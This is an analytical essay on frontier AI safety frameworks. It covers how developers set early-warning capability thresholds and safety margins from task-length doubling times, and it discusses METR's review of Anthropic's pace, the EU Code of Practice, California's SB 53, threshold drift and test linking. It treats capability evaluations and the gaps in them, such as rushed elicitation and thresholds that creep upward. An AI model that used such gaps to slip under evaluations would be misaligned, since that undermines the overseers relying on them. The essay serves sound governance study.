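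The calendar rule is the only old figure with an obvious successor, the Risk Reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026. These reports cover the company's models as a group, so their timing doesn't follow any one model's progress. Google now ties its full assessments to releases and runs smaller checks after each round of post-training. Its alert threshold therefore has to leave room for the whole jump from one model to the next, which could be any size.

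### From a doubling time to a threshold

Evaluators can avoid one of the conversions by measuring capability as the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup> in the *T* months between assessments. A model just below the warning threshold must still be below the dangerous length at the next assessment, so the threshold can be no higher than the dangerous length divided by that factor.

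Suppose specialists judge that the attack on the water plant would take a skilled person ten hours, and the developer assesses its models every six months. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so the warning threshold can be no higher than 5.9 hours. In 2026 the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The six-month growth factor is then about 2.4, which lowers the maximum threshold to 4.1 hours.

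If a developer kept the old warning threshold, a model measured at 5.8 hours wouldn't trigger it. But at the faster rate, the model's successors would reach ten hours in less than four months, more than two months before the next assessment.

The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that newer models had exceeded both trends. These few models don't establish a new doubling time, but they show that 41% is not a cautious figure. The table gives the highest safe position for the warning as a share of the dangerous length. Its three-month doubling time is hypothetical.

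| Doubling time | Three months' notice | Six months' notice | Nine months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| 4.7 months | 64% | 41% | 27% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The size of the margin depends only on the ratio of notice to doubling time. Testing every three months with a 4.7-month doubling time allows a slightly higher warning threshold than testing every six months did with an eight-month doubling time. A developer can therefore respond to faster progress by testing more often instead of lowering the threshold, and Google includes more frequent testing among its options.

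A developer that assesses its models every six months probably needs a margin closer to nine months. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month to finish a round of tests, and building safeguards might take another two. At the 4.7-month rate, that margin would put the warning threshold at 2.7 hours. A model at that threshold might get into the office network and do little else, so whoever describes the borderline model needs to know the pace of progress first. A threshold this low will also flag more models that are harmless.

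Testing more often can also rush the work. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid this, after finishing a round of tests three days late so that staff could improve their elicitation. If capabilities double every eight months, models advance by about 30% in the extra three months, so the longer interval is justified if careful elicitation reveals at least 30% more ability than a rushed test would. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have to reveal 56% more.

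The ten-hour figure is the weakest number in the calculation. If seven hours were enough to be dangerous, a warning at 4.1 hours would come at 59% of the true level, which is safe only at the old, slower rate. The doubling time is also an average over many models, and a single new model can jump well ahead of it. Task length also does not capture the kind of task. A model may handle four hours of careful programming but fail at a ten-minute task that requires hiding from a defender.

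### Better tools after release

A model can become more dangerous without further training by its developer, because users build better tools for it. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques a moderately resourced group could use. Anthropic left headroom for the possibility that customers would fine-tune a model or that someone would steal it, but said these effects were very difficult to estimate. Google's 2024 framework also counted abilities a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and tools.

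Suppose better tools let people get 1.5 times the task length out of a model within six months of its release. Combined with the 4.7-month doubling time, this would lower the warning threshold from 4.1 hours to about 2.8. That is probably too low, because the trend already includes some improvement in the tools that testers used on successive models. The developer should allow only for the gains that its testers are likely to miss.

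A developer that hosts its model will assess it again and can add safeguards then. A developer can't withdraw a model once the weights have been published or stolen, so the margin has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### When the pace doubles

In November 2026 METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on staff interviews and about eleven weeks of access to internal data. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023.

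The finding has several weaknesses. The speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, and METR's researchers partly disagreed. Anthropic also redacted much of the detail. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a full account would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

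If METR is right, any margin Anthropic had measured in test scores would last about half as long as a year earlier, even with the same test and threshold. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a developer that scheduled its tests by raw computing power would have missed it. A developer should have been able to detect it by measuring effective compute well, because that measure also accounts for better algorithms.

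A doubled pace is also one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that an earlier version had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. The company based its decision on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

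The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about Anthropic's rate of progress. Anthropic acted on a forecast, which in effect built the safety margin into the level and let the company declare the level before a model had reached it. But outsiders have no score to compare with the declaration, so they would need Anthropic's forecast and its assumptions to judge whether the declaration came early enough.

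A developer can also gain time by slowing down. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. At a 4.7-month doubling time, task length grows by about 7% in 14 days and 23% in six weeks. The 14-day wait is too short to serve as a margin between levels, but it gives staff time to finish testing a model before using it to develop others.

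### Tiers and margins in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. For each serious risk they identify, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, a developer can use other criteria but must justify them.

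The developer must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, for safeguards that fail or are circumvented, and for errors in the assessment, which are more likely if elicitation was poor or past assessments were inaccurate. By that standard, Google DeepMind should have widened its CBRN margin after Deep Think, which crossed the alert threshold and possibly the CCL in the same round of tests.

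The Code sets no figure or unit for the safety margin. It requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer needs this forecast to convert a margin in score into a margin in time. If companies published it with each framework, readers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

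A signatory could satisfy these provisions by judging the risk cautiously, without setting an early-warning threshold. The word "measurable" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's CB-2, for example, is a description that no published test measures.

### Should an alarm move the threshold?

Google's current framework allows staff to move an alert threshold if a model that has reached it turns out to be far from the CCL and to pose acceptable risks. The 2024 version had no such rule. Under that version, if a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would pause work or take other steps, such as introducing "more precise" early-warning tests.

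There is a good case for the current rule, because the investigation that follows an alarm often provides the best available evidence of where the level lies. Suppose a model completes seven break-ins, and specialists then spend a month watching novices use it against a full-scale copy of the plant. If none of the novices gets near the pump controls, the developer has learned that seven is well short of the level. If it leaves the warning at six, every later model will set off the alarm, which will no longer show which models are getting closer to the level. Google DeepMind's cyber alert has had this problem since 2025.

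The danger is that the warning threshold rises as models become more capable. If the developer resets it to one break-in above each model that turns out to be harmless, models that complete seven, nine and eleven break-ins would move it to eight, ten and twelve. Each decision might be reasonable, but the threshold would then be higher than the level itself, which the specialists had set at ten. If the specialists were wrong about ten, the developer should revise the level openly and explain why, instead of letting the threshold exceed it.

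Investigations can also go wrong. If each one has a one-in-five chance of clearing a model that is close to the level, a developer that investigates four such models has a 59% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The errors mostly push the threshold upward. Staff investigate the models that cross the threshold, so they often learn that it was too low, but they rarely learn that it was too high because nobody looks closely at the models that stay below it. A developer could correct for this by investigating a few of those models as well.

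Google can also adjust its thresholds when faster progress makes the buffer too small, which would normally mean lowering them. Outsiders may not hear when a threshold is raised or lowered, because the framework's disclosure section covers models that have reached a CCL and pose an unmitigated risk to the public, not changes to an alert threshold. When Google DeepMind recalibrated its CBRN threshold soon after a model had crossed it, readers could not tell whether the change was a correction or drift.

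Keeping the old threshold and adding a higher one would avoid much of the trouble. In the example, six would still mean "investigate", and the developer could add a second warning that triggers the first time a model reaches the pump controls without help. Readers could then compare each new model with the old threshold, and the developer would not have to repeat a month-long trial for every model that passed it.

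### Keeping a standard when the test changes

AI developers need new test tasks because published ones end up in training data and old ones become too easy as models improve. School tests also need new questions every year, because pupils would pass the old ones around. Testing programmes keep the standard constant by repeating some questions from the previous test and using them to place both tests on one scale of difficulty. They then set the new pass mark at the score a borderline candidate on the old test would be expected to get on the new one.

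Take the twelve break-ins with a pass mark of six, and assume for simplicity that the borderline model has an even chance at each. The developer keeps four of them and replaces the other eight with harder ones. Results from older models show that the odds of success on a new break-in are a third of those on an old one, so the borderline model's chance falls from 50% to 25%. Its expected score on the new set is

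(4 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.25) = 2 + 2 = 4

The equivalent pass mark is therefore four. If the developer keeps it at six on the harder test, the threshold rises, because a model now has to be good enough to complete about eight of the original twelve.

Four common tasks are too few to support this in practice, because one lucky success would change a model's result on them by 25 percentage points. But AI developers, unlike schools, can give both tests in full to last year's test-takers, because they still have last year's models. Staff would have to give the models the same tools and number of attempts each time. Google DeepMind, which gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools than its predecessor had, could have run Gemini 3 Pro a second time under the old conditions for comparison.

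A developer that published an entry like the following, which is invented, would let outsiders check whether it had kept its standard.

> On 1 March, before testing our new model, we replaced eight of the twelve break-ins because recent models were completing nearly all of them. We ran five older models on both sets, with the same tools and one attempt at each task. A model that completes six break-ins in the old set completes about four in the new one, so we have moved the alert threshold from six to four. The same two of the five models exceed each set's threshold. Our estimate of the dangerous level has not changed.

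This information would not help an attacker, and it would settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's change of autonomy tasks in 2024. Nobody outside the company had scores from the same models on both versions of the tasks.

Linking preserves the original standard, including any mistake the developer made in setting it. It also works only while the old and new tasks measure much the same skill. Google DeepMind could not have linked its single-skill hacking challenges to its simulations of whole attacks, because a model may improve greatly at one and hardly at all at the other. When the tasks differ this much, the developer needs a new panel and a new pass mark, and should say that it has set a new standard.

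### What California requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, an AI transparency law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material modification, publish the new version and a justification for the change.

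The law doesn't define "material", and this duty applies to changes in the framework itself. Google's framework contains no scores for its alert thresholds, so Google could probably change one without modifying the document. A company that writes these scores into its framework would have to justify changing them, which gives companies a reason to leave them out. A company also has 30 days to publish its reason, so it could change a threshold, assess a model against the new one and release the model before publishing.

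Anthropic does more than this in some respects. It publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has separate sections on its revised thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Google's list of changes for version 3.1 includes "more detail on our risk management process" but omits the new wording on alert thresholds.

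OpenAI is likely to be a harder case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its framework in August 2026. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical for cyber attacks under the old version. When the new version appears, SB 53's rule on modifications will require OpenAI to justify the changes, but not to say whether Astra would keep that rating under the new version.
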